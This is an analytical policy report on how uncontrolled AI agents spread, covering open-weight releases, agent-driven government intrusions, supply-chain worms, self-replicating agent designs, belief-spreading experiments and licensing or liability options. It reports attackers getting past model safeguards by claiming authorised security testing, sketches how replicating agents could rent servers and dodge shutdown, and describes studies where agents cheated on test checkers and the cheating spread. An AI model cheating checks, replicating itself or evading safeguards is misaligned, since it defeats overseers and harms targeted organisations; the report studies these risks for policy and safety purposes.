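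The report makes 12 recommendations, and *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones. The chairmen want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for establishing where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the AI components in a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and have the government evaluate those models systematically.

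They object to Chinese models rather than open ones, and an American open-weight programme would add to the supply of models that nobody can recall. Banning Chinese models from federal work would also not stop a hacker who has already downloaded one. The provenance standard and the bill of materials are more useful here because they would at least help a company find out whether it was running a model that had turned out to be dangerous.

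### Misuse by people

The most detailed account of misuse concerns an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. Dream, an Israeli security company, published it on 12 August after recovering an archive of 1,395 files generated by the operation. Dream did not name the country, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises the findings. Over about four days, up to eight agents at a time carried out 12 waves of attacks, compromising 85 government accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel records. When one route was blocked, the agents searched vulnerability databases and published research for others and ranked them by their chance of success. Separate agents rechecked the results.

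The agents exploited familiar kinds of weakness. Some passwords followed a pattern based on employee numbers, and one system accepted unsigned login tokens. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes how the agents followed a link in a government portal's code to a public site, where they found the official guide to the national login system.

Lagonsin writes that the attack moved into a nuclear safety agency, but *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports only that the agents scanned the agency for vulnerabilities. The narrower claim seems safer, especially because Dream, which works with governments on security, declined to share its data with Blanchard and Satter.

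Accounts also differ on how independently the agents acted. Dream describes a system that did not need human direction at each step. Taiwan's digital ministry said the attackers had combined manual work with agents such as OpenClaw. Cris Thomas, a security researcher whom Blanchard and Satter quote, pointed out that somebody still had to choose the target and set the objective. These accounts are compatible if a person planned the campaign and stepped in occasionally.

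The case is better evidence about open scaffolds than about open weights, although it is often cited as a danger of open AI. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT notes that nobody outside the operation knows which model powered it. Dream found that the attackers got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as authorised security testing. An attacker who had already trained the refusals out of an open model would hardly have needed that pretext, so the model was probably either closed or open with its safeguards intact.

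A similar attack targeted Thailand's finance ministry. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, by the security company Hunt.io, describes logs from three directories that the operator had left open on a server. A Hermes agent had explored the ministry's network in "YOLO" mode, which lets it act without asking for approval. The operator still gave it instructions, such as telling it to list a folder that included personnel records. A Security Affairs article of the same title adds that Hunt.io found no evidence that the files had left the ministry.

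Open weights may have mattered more in South Korea, where an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The House chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek publishes weights but also sells hosted access, so the attacker may not have relied on the open release.

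People have misused closed models in much the same way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an attacker who manipulated Claude into carrying out intrusions with little human oversight. But Anthropic could see what its customer was doing and intervene, which nobody can do when an attacker runs a model on private machines.

In the Taiwanese and Thai cases, someone used agents to attack a target and collected the results. The agents may count as uncontrolled, since no accountable person could stop them, but there is no sign that they kept running without their operators. Deliberate misuse of this kind is a serious harm that a count of loose agents would not include.

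### Agents left to run

OpenClaw made it common to leave an agent running. It and Moltbook, the social network for agents, surged in popularity in late January 2026. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that 1.5 million agents had joined Moltbook within days, and *Agents of Chaos*, an academic study of such agents, gives 2.6 million registrations in the first weeks. Both figures count accounts, and it was often hard to tell whether an agent or a person had written a post.

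Most OpenClaw agents have an owner who could switch them off but may not be paying attention, so they are more like livestock behind poor fencing than animals set free on purpose. The Automaton project came closer to deliberate release. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an early 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the project's creator as wanting to let self-replicating agents loose. Vitalik Buterin, a well-known figure in cryptocurrency, tried to talk him out of it.

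The essay mainly describes how agents could spread without copying a model. One OpenClaw agent differs from another in a few text files totalling about 50 kilobytes. The weights of a large model can be a terabyte, roughly twenty million times as much. To replicate, an agent would rent a server or find a free one, install OpenClaw from its public repository, copy its own files across and start the program. The new agent could call the same hosted model as the old one, or a different company's.

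To pay for model access, these agents would need money, which they might earn, beg or steal. The essay considers four ways to stop them: server companies could shut down their machines, model providers could refuse their requests, financial companies could block their payments, and defenders could exploit flaws in the scaffold. Each works against an agent that stays in one place with one provider, but none is reliable against one that uses cryptocurrency, runs on a network with no central operator and can fall back on an open model.

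The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which do costly damage but don't threaten civilisation. In 2021, police from eight countries broke up the network behind the malware Emotet, but the malware was spreading again within a year. In the discussion below the essay, its author put the chance of serious harm from self-replicating agents in 2026 at under 20%.

That estimate relied partly on model providers being able to block early replicators. Open models were then poor at long tasks, so these agents would depend on a few closed ones. A commenter objected that blocking couldn't stop an agent that was able to move between providers or to a model on its own machine. The author agreed that blocking would get much harder once there was a varied population of agents. Recent progress in open models has strengthened the objection.

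Another commenter expected replicators to make many copies with few resources each, rather than a few copies with more. Agents are bad at keeping money, so one with a full wallet might do better to split the funds among a hundred copies. If a thief emptied one wallet, the other 99 copies could carry on. This would raise propagule pressure with little loss to the parent.

Some participants thought clumsy early replicators might be useful because they would alarm the public before more capable ones appeared. Others answered that the warning would lose its value if people learned that defenders had held back on purpose. That reply seems right, and defenders do not need to arrange a warning, because their defences are already imperfect.

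*Persona self replication experiment*, published on LessWrong in April, tested whether an agent's character could survive a change of model. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to support a persona from online communities whose members believe they have "awakened" an AI. They then had the persona direct its own copying, first to the ordinary GPT-4o and then to Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. They report that the copying worked on both models and that the original had trouble telling a copy from itself. The original's judgment is a weak test of likeness, and the copies did not have to pay their bills or avoid being shut down. But the result does suggest that an agent cut off from one company's model could continue on another.

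### The case for openness

There is fairly strong evidence that open release has benefited research. Fudan University's replication tests and Palisade's chain of copies both used open-weight models. *Agents of Chaos* gave continuously running agents email accounts and permanent storage on an isolated server, to find out which failures appear when agents can change their own set-up. Companies could offer outside researchers some of this access without publishing weights, but the researchers would then need permission from the company they were studying.

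Chinese models also have real economic benefits, which their critics acknowledge. In the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen accept that these models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more room for customisation. Slashdot reports that the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase has publicly recommended Chinese models to cut costs. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) also raises the question of whether American companies have a good alternative to expensive closed models at home and cheap open ones from China. Members of Congress are considering a bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

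Users often benefit from nobody being able to recall a model. A company with its own copy can keep using it even if the developer raises prices, goes bankrupt or withdraws from the market. The House chairmen mention reports that China has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction would leave American companies without the next model, but they would still have the current one.

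The argument that open models help defenders is plausible but has less public evidence behind it. A security team can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential logs to a host, and can train it not to refuse legitimate work that resembles an attack. But the same changes help attackers, who need only one important weakness that defenders haven't repaired, and many organisations are slow to make repairs. The public record may understate the benefit to defenders, because break-ins are reported more often than repairs.

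### What nobody counts

No authority keeps a register of unattended agents. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions 51,000 public copies of the OpenClaw code, but a copy of the code may never run, and one installation can support several agents. A company that hosts a model can see an agent's requests but may not know whether anyone is supervising the agent, and it can't see agents that use local models.

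Investigators could describe the attacks in Taiwan and Thailand in detail because they obtained files from the operations. Operators who leave no such files and agents that do no obvious harm are less likely to appear in the record. Tenable's count of seven agent-driven incidents by three actors is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate of the total.

Tracing harm to a particular publication is harder still. An investigator would have to identify the model, which may have a new name and altered weights, and then judge whether the attacker could have done the same with another model. Benefits are hard to trace for a similar reason, since Airbnb might have built much the same assistant on a closed model at a higher price.

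Download statistics also can't show what share of installations give rise to a loose agent, which is the number missing from the earlier comparison of release and escape. The same total includes Airbnb's customer service and a criminal's hacking tool.

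## Spread between deployments through packages, shared tools and instructions

Release and escape both begin with somebody who knows that they are handling an AI agent. The contaminant, stowaway and corridor pathways don't require this knowledge, since a programmer who installs an update or opens a shared project may not know what else it contains. Harmful material spread in these ways in several well-documented incidents in 2026. Most of it was ordinary malware, so the incidents are better evidence about carriers, such as updates and shared projects, than about agents.

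### What can travel

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes a chain of copies in which each agent passed on its weights, scaffold and prompt. Smaller parts can also spread, and what they can do depends on what is already at the destination.

| What travels | What it needs on arrival | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A scaffold, suitable processors and a task | A new agent |
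| Scaffold | Access to a model, and a task | A new agent |
| Memory or persona file | A scaffold that reads it, and access to a model | A particular agent resumes somewhere else |
| Instruction | An agent that reads and follows it | An existing agent does something different |
| Learned habit | An agent that sees the behaviour and copies it | An existing agent behaves differently |

Weights, a scaffold or a memory file can bring an agent to a machine that had none. The spread of an instruction or a habit is closer to infection than to invasion, because it only changes an agent that is already there. The same study similarly distinguishes the threat of models that copy themselves from that of a prompt spreading between AI applications, as happened in a 2024 experiment.

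An invading agent has to find computing power and a way to pay for it, but an infected agent's owner already supplies both. Infection could therefore spread quickly even if machines with suitable processors are scarce. But an infected agent still runs where its owner put it, and the owner can switch it off, so it doesn't count as uncontrolled.

Rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus invaded Australia by infecting rabbits, and biologists would count the virus as the introduced organism. One could similarly treat a self-spreading instruction as the invader and the agents as its hosts. That would be a sensible way to study the instruction, but a count of uncontrolled agents shouldn't include the hosts.

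Persona files are harder to classify. If a file from elsewhere overwrites an agent's persona, the agent acts as a new character, but the machine, model and owner stay the same. It seems best to call this infection too, because the owner can still switch the agent off.

### Software packages and add-ons

On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised update to Cline, an AI coding assistant, on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a security advisory, describes the update as identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw. About eight hours later, Cline's maintainers published a clean version, flagged the tainted one and cancelled the credential. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) cites a count by the security company StepSecurity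 of roughly 4,000 downloads by then. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

The advisory rates the severity as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. OpenClaw contains no model, so the update delivered up to 4,000 scaffolds rather than agents. Still, the incident suggests how much propagule pressure one popular package could produce in a working day.

Strictly, this was a release with the package as its vector, because somebody put OpenClaw in the package on purpose. But the developers who installed the package got OpenClaw unknowingly, like a farmer who buys plants with fire ants in the soil. The malware cases that follow also began with a deliberate act, so in none of them did an agent's files get into a package by mistake.

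Agent add-ons can also carry contaminants. Many coding assistants get extra tools from MCP servers, programs that connect to an agent through a common protocol. Antipov (2026), in *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер*, describes an npm worm that used a fake MCP server to reach coding assistants, stole developers' keys and spread further through the assistants. An add-on fits the biologists' contaminant category well because it is tied to what it carries. Only agents use add-ons, so anything in them meant for an agent will reach one.

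### Settings that travel with a code repository

Programmers keep code in repositories, which often also hold settings for the tools used to edit the code. Anyone who copies a repository also copies its settings, whatever the code does, so the settings could easily carry a stowaway.

In June 2026 a worm called Miasma spread this way. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, reports that an attacker with access to a contributor's account added settings files to a Microsoft project on GitHub. The files stole login details from developers who opened the project in any of several coding tools, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI. GitHub responded on 5 June by disabling 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations, which took 105 seconds according to Jones (2026), in *GitHub nukes 70+ Microsoft repos, breaks CI/CD pipelines, following suspected worm infections*. The worm may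 have reached fewer repositories than GitHub disabled. The shutdown also broke automated processes that relied on the repositories, which GitHub restored only after a review.

Microsoft's own researchers had published an analysis of the worm three days earlier, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026). They had traced it through more than 90 versions of packages from Red Hat, another software company. The infected versions carried authentic signatures because they had gone through Red Hat's normal publishing process. The Microsoft project had also been breached about a month before, and the security company Cloudsmith suggested that nobody had fully replaced the credentials exposed then. This incomplete clean-up probably made the second attack possible, although GitHub responded fast enough to limit it.

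### Registries and shared libraries

A public registry is a borderline case of a corridor. It is open to everyone, like the sea, but people built it and could filter what passes through it, like a canal. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the worm got into more than 400 packages in August 2026. The two billion figure is the number of times those packages are normally installed each month, which indicates how much a registry connects but not how many machines the worm reached.

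Corridors are easier to identify inside an organisation. OpenAI's package service became one when agents in supposedly separate sandboxes used it to find one another. In an experiment it reported in September 2026, Google DeepMind deliberately gave a shared library to 100 agents working on 71 open mathematics problems. The system added every accepted proof to the library, where all the agents could read it.

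One agent found a way to get worthless proofs past the automatic checker. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how agents searching the library for good techniques then found the fraudulent proofs instead. Within 85 minutes of the start, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

About a quarter of the agents objected to the cheat. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) explains that they had a private channel for reporting bugs and grievances, but nobody was monitoring it. They also couldn't stop the spread themselves, so the cheat went on until there were no problems left. DeepMind thinks competitive pressure led initially reluctant agents to cheat.

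Such links will probably become more common. Anthropic thinks exchanges between agents could outnumber all exchanges involving people before anyone understands how to make them go well.

### Beliefs that agents pass on

DeepMind's library spread a trick rather than an agent, so it was a corridor for infection. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied infection directly by designing messages to persuade an agent to adopt a belief and pass it on. In one set of experiments, they planted a message in one of six agents working together on a software project. Harmless beliefs generally spread better than harmful ones. One group of Claude agents took up a love of whales and began writing code to translate whale calls. A message urging AI to dominate humans spread among agents based on Gemini 3 Flash and two Chinese models, but GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models in the test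 resisted it.

The other experiments used chains of agents that met in pairs. After each meeting the researchers wiped the agents' working memory, so a belief could survive only in their files. If a carrier converts a proportion p of the agents it meets, the belief keeps spreading when each carrier meets more than 1/p agents, or more than five at p = 0.2.

Some messages lasted for ten handovers, but many changed on the way. A message about American dominance turned into a discussion of how much the agents depended on Linux, yet it kept spreading, which suggests that a belief can lose its harmful content without becoming less infectious. A brief warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

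### Vaid's experiments on cheating

These messages were built to spread. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether ordinary bad behaviour would also spread when agents could see one another's work. Vaid, of Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and recorded the design and predictions for each experiment in advance. The experiments used six commercial models, but about four-fifths of the agents ran on one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

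Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. So an agent that passed the faulty test had almost certainly cheated.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's previous submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. A follow-up experiment showed that most of this increase came from one sentence telling agents that the system would accept any code that passed the tests. Of the agents working alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

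Seeing somebody else's cheat had a larger effect. These results come from several of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
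| An accepted cheat, and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| The same warning, with no label on the cheat | 20% |

Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably contribute. The first is that the label works as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. The second is that agents learn from the record that a cheat can succeed where honest code fails, which would explain why a third of them cheated even after the reviewer had rejected nearly every example. In the first experiment, the cheaters all wrote their own code, so they copied an idea rather than a file.

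The effect varied between models. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in the record it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

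In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) tried something similar, planting an approved cheat in a software project and running Claude Code on the project 200 times. No run copied the cheat, which fits Vaid's result for Claude. But no run removed it either, so it would still have been there for the next agent, which might use a model more likely to copy it.

The habit of cheating carried over to new problems within the same conversation, but much less through notes alone. Among agents that went straight on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, compared with 32% if the first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

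Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see its six neighbours' submissions from the previous round, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where the honest agents posted warnings, that share reached only 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

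That comparison probably overstates the influence of neighbours. In the first round after the planted cheat, only six agents in each network could have seen it. They were about 3% of the agents that Vaid had not planted, yet 11% cheated. Some of the others seem to have cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail, since in a separate test 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. The choice of problem also mattered, as none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat in the networks that worked on a different problem. If the 2% includes those networks, part of the gap is due to the problem rather than the neighbours.

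The team experiments are stronger evidence that cheating spreads along connections, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. They provide no evidence about replication, since Vaid decided how many agents there were and no agent started another or moved to a new machine. The models' weights never changed either. A security team could have ended the outbreak by closing the conversations and clearing the record, which would not work against agents that had copied themselves elsewhere.

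Infection could still make an invasion worse. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misbehaviour agents pick up from their context may be correlated across instances. If willingness to break out of a sandbox spread as easily as cheating on a test, a laboratory might face many attempts at once rather than occasional ones. This is speculation, because Vaid tested only one kind of rule-breaking.

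### Publishers and platforms

Biologists class an organism as a contaminant if it has a tie to the goods it travels with. In software, this test can conflict with the more practical question of who could have inspected the carrier. OpenClaw looks like a stowaway because it had no particular tie to Cline and could have come with any package. But it also looks like a contaminant, because it was inside a product that Cline's maintainers publish and can check. Miasma travelled inside Red Hat's packages and then in the settings of Microsoft's repositories, so the same worm would get a different label from one week to the next. A settings file could itself be classed either way, since it is part of the cargo for someone copying the repository but part of the machinery for the tool that loads it.

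The biological labels are more useful for identifying who is responsible, which is the exporter for a contaminant and the carrier for a stowaway. The software equivalents are the publisher, who knows what a package should contain, and the platform, which can see unusual activity across many publishers and remove things quickly. In the Cline case, the publisher had lost control of a credential and also made the repair. In the Miasma case, the publisher had apparently left an old weakness open, and the platform contained the damage. But Microsoft, the publisher, owns GitHub, the platform, so the case is weak evidence of how unrelated publishers and platforms would divide the blame.

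Sometimes the platform is mainly at fault. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, describes a weakness in a system that npm provides for publishers to prove their identity. Cline had moved to this kind of publishing after the February attack. A publisher that follows good advice can thus become more dependent on the platform, and it would be odd to blame the publisher if the platform's check then failed.

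There is also a financial reason to put some of the responsibility on platforms. *How to manage biological invasions under globalization* argues that the people whose actions cause invasions seldom bear legal responsibility, so trade imposes costs that traders do not pay. It suggests using tariffs to make exporters pay for the harm. Many software packages are free and published by volunteers, so there is no price to add a tariff to and often nobody who could pay for the damage. A large platform can afford to check what it carries, although it may not know whether an odd file belongs in a package.

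None of this helps much with infection inside one organisation, where the same company usually runs the agents, the shared record and the acceptance check on their work. Vaid recommends that such a system label work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents cannot see.

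## Licensing and liability as controls on release

Licences and liability seem the natural controls on release because people who release a species or publish a model's weights know they are doing it. A government can therefore require a permit beforehand and make them pay for any harm afterwards. A programmer who unknowingly installs a tainted package has no reason to ask permission first. Biologists' experience suggests that permits can work well when testers know what to look for. Liability is more doubtful, because it depends on finding the person responsible and on that person having enough money to pay. Courts have also long applied the strictest form of liability to escapes.

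### Permits for biological control

The longest record of licensed release comes from the biological control of weeds. Researchers look in a weed's native region for an insect or fungus that attacks it, then apply to release that organism where the weed is invasive. In the United States, they petition the Department of Agriculture. *Genetic Biocontrol for Invasive Species* explains that because a release is permanent, the organism must first be tested extensively in quarantine, mainly to find out which plants it can live on.

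New Zealand has one of the most respected systems. Under a 1996 law, applicants must argue that a new organism's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and the regulator grades possible harm on a five-step scale from minimal to massive. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, adapted this scale to grade the harm from past releases around the world. Of 512 organisms released to control weeds, four (0.8%) had reduced the populations of plants other than their targets, and 91.6% had no recorded effect on other plants.

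Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, counted any attack on another plant, however slight, and so got a higher figure, 60 of 457 organisms (13.1%). The share fell from 18.2% of organisms first released up to 1960 to 9.9% of those first released between 1991 and 2008, as testing improved, although a fall of that size could be due to chance. Both reviews include only damage that somebody noticed, and Hinz and colleagues want more systematic monitoring after release.

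The tests were seldom wrong. There were only four cases in which an organism attacked a plant that researchers had tested and judged safe. About half of the attacks were predictable from what people knew before the release, and in nearly all the others, nobody had tested the plant. Most failures thus came from the choice of plants to test or from regulators' priorities. In 1969, for example, officials released a weevil in the United States to control thistles after tests showed it was safe for crops. It later attacked native thistles, which few people valued at the time.

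A permit also protects only the country that issues it. In the 1950s, people released a cactus moth on Caribbean islands to control local cacti they considered weeds. The moth later reached Florida, by accident or unaided, and has severely damaged a native cactus there. Hinz and colleagues found that 67 of the 457 organisms had spread or been carried by accident to other countries. People in any country with an internet connection can download model weights on the day they are published.

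Strict screening can also block useful insects. According to a summary by EPPO, the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization, 65.7% of the weeds targeted for biological control were at least partly controlled. In *Successes We May Not Have Had*, Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues reviewed five successful insects in the United States and concluded that regulators today would probably approve none of them, even though tests had generally predicted their risks correctly or overstated them. Refusing an insect leaves the weed in place, and nobody reports the damage that the insect would have prevented.

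It is unclear how much of this success would carry over to AI models. An insect that eats one plant tends to eat its relatives, and three-quarters of the recorded attacks were on plants in the same family as the weed, so testers know where to look first. Researchers also choose insects with narrow diets, whereas developers want a general-purpose model to be good at nearly everything. Model testers have no equivalent of a plant family tree for deciding which misuse to try next, and users can retrain the model after it has passed the tests. A model permit might therefore work about as well as the permit for the thistle weevil, which was sound on the hazards people had thought of. At a minimum, the tests would have to include versions of the model with the refusals trained out.

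### The European split between release and contained use

European Union law on genetically modified organisms is the closest legal precedent for sorting rules by pathway. Directive 2001/18/EC governs deliberate release, the intentional introduction of an organism into the environment without specific containment measures. Directive 2009/41/EC governs contained use, which is work with modified micro-organisms behind barriers.

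| | Deliberate release | Contained use |
|---|---|---|
| What the applicant assesses | Effects on health and the environment once the organism is at large | The risk class of the work, from 1 to 4, and the barriers it needs |
| Permission | Consent before any release | Consent for the two highest classes; lighter notification rules for the others |
| Afterwards | Monitoring; consent to sell lasts at most ten years before renewal | Immediate reports of accidents, and emergency plans for serious dangers |

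It is easy to tell whether a use is contained, because that depends on whether the barriers exist and not on what the user says about them. Under a rule like this, a company that tested a dangerous agent without real confinement could not call the test contained.

Two details of the release directive would also suit AI. Placing an organism on the market includes giving it away, so a publisher of model weights could not avoid the rules by charging nothing. Supplying an organism to another laboratory that will keep it under strict containment doesn't count as placing it on the market, so a developer would need a permit to post weights publicly but not to share them with researchers who kept them on secured machines.

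The release directive follows a "step by step" principle, which lets a developer reduce containment and increase the scale of a release only if the previous step went well. For a model, the steps might be internal testing, then hosted access, then publication of the weights. Hosting a model for some months is a little like a field trial, since the developer can watch how people misuse it and can still withdraw it. But the trial is incomplete, because a hosted model keeps safeguards that people will remove from a published one.

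In the EU, the pathway determines what an operator must show in advance, but an operator whose organism escapes is liable on much the same terms as one who released it. The Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 lists both contained use and deliberate release among the activities whose operators must pay for environmental damage even if they were not at fault. Member states may excuse an operator who followed a permit and wasn't negligent.

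### The law on publishing models

Neither the EU nor California requires a licence to publish a model's weights. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but it exempts open-source models from some of them. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and let people use, change and redistribute the model. A qualifying developer doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

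The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must notify the European Commission, test for serious risks and reduce them, secure the model, and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but such an order would not reach other people's copies of published weights. The Act's preamble acknowledges that compliance may be harder to secure after an open-source release, but the Act does not require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model.

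California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law covers open weights because letting other people copy or modify a model counts as deploying it, but developers only have to disclose their risk assessments, not reach a particular result. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face would not have met that test, although a separate provision on models that deceive their developers might have covered it.

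The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, comes closer to licensing. It would forbid developers to deploy the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Developers would not have to pass the tests, so the bill would not quite create a permit system. The House chairmen's recommendations concern procurement and the origin of models, and would not require a licence to publish a model.

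The United States briefly planned to license the export of model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that covered the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones, so a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer abroad but not to post them for everybody. The department rescinded the rule in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply. The exemption made sense in a rule meant to keep secrets from rivals, because a published model is no longer secret, but it would make no sense in a rule about models that might escape.

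### Whether publication should need a licence

The best argument for licensing is that it applies before publication, when one identifiable party holds the weights and a regulator can still refuse permission. Once the weights are published, there is no one a regulator can usefully give orders to. A permit requirement also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the most about the model. And it gives some weight to the interests of people who would bear the risk but have no say in the decision, such as the owners of poorly secured computers.

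The most practical objection to an American licence is that it would not bind foreign publishers, and the leading open models are mostly Chinese. Americans could still download these models unless the government also banned possession. Such a ban would be much harder to enforce and would affect companies such as Airbnb that run the models responsibly.

Licensing could also do harm by wrongly refusing releases, as it probably has with insects. A large company can handle months of paperwork, but a university group might give up. Established companies with closed models would have a commercial reason to lobby for difficult tests. Defenders of open models add that a regulator should consider how much a new model increases the danger beyond what is already public. This is a good test, but if regulators apply it to one model at a time, a series of releases could all pass, each only slightly more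 dangerous than the last.

American developers might also have a constitutional defence. In the 1990s the US government required licences to export strong encryption software, and treated posting the code online as an export. Academics sued, the government relaxed its rules, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Courts have not settled whether it also protects model weights. The case for weights may be weaker, because people read source code to learn how a program works, but almost nobody can learn anything from reading billions of numbers.

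A general licence for open weights looks hard to justify unless the main producing countries agree on one. A narrower licence, for models clearly more dangerous than any already public, is easier to justify even if it only delays publication, because some months of hosted access would give defenders time to repair the flaws that the model can find. The case for a licence is stronger still for weights packaged with a scaffold that starts an uncontrolled agent with a single command, since few legitimate users need such a package. A prohibition would make more sense than a licence for deliberately launching such an agent, because anyone who does so is unlikely to apply for a permit.

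### What a publisher would expect to pay

Liability is attractive because no official has to judge the model. If publishers must pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to investigate the risks themselves and to hold back a model when the expected harm exceeds the benefit. This works only if they expect to pay for all of the harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm and that the publisher has $2 billion in assets.

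Expected harm: 0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million

Expected payment: 0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million

The publisher cannot pay more than it has, so it faces only 4% of the $500 million expected harm, or $20 million. Economists call such a defendant "judgment proof". A safety programme that cost $100 million and halved the risk would be worth $250 million to the public but only $10 million to the publisher, so the publisher would have no financial reason to fund it. A company with $100 billion in assets would face the full $500 million. Liability would therefore restrain the richest publishers most and could push risky releases towards publishers with few assets.

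The expected payment also depends on whether victims can win in court. If they had a one in four chance of tracing the harm to the publication, it would drop to $5 million. It would be close to zero for an anonymous publisher, or for a foreign one whose assets the court can't reach. Even when the origin is clear, the harm usually comes about through someone else's deliberate crime, and courts are often reluctant to make a supplier pay for what a criminal did with the goods.

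The lawsuits now testing AI companies' liability mostly avoid these difficulties. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT under the state's consumer protection law and the common law. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state wants to hold Altman personally liable (National Law Review, 2026). In a private case against Character Technologies over a chatbot user's suicide, a federal court refused in part to dismiss claims that included strict liability (National Law Review, 2026).

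The companies in the chatbot cases released their products in the everyday sense, but they kept the weights and served users directly, so the plaintiffs know whom to sue and which product to blame. If a stranger used a renamed, retrained open model to empty someone's bank account, the victim would know neither, so victories in the chatbot cases would do little to help.

Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap. A publisher required to carry $50 billion of cover would pay at least $500 million for it, whatever its own assets, if the insurer priced the risk correctly. American nuclear operators have a similar system, in which each plant buys insurance and all of them contribute to a shared pool, for a total of about $16 billion. Insurers have little experience pricing the risks of open models and might refuse to cover some at any price. They would then in effect be licensing releases,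 and the insurance requirement, like any licence, would not reach publishers abroad.

### Pythons with nobody to sue

Florida has faced this problem with the Burmese python, which has devastated the mammals of the Everglades. The snakes probably descend from pets that owners and breeders released. In *Python Hunting*, Stone and Stone apply the case to AI-driven machines that keep running after their owners abandon them, such as a driverless taxi that pays for its own charging out of its fares. They observe that the state has nobody to sue for the pythons, and that no defendant could afford to pay for the damage.

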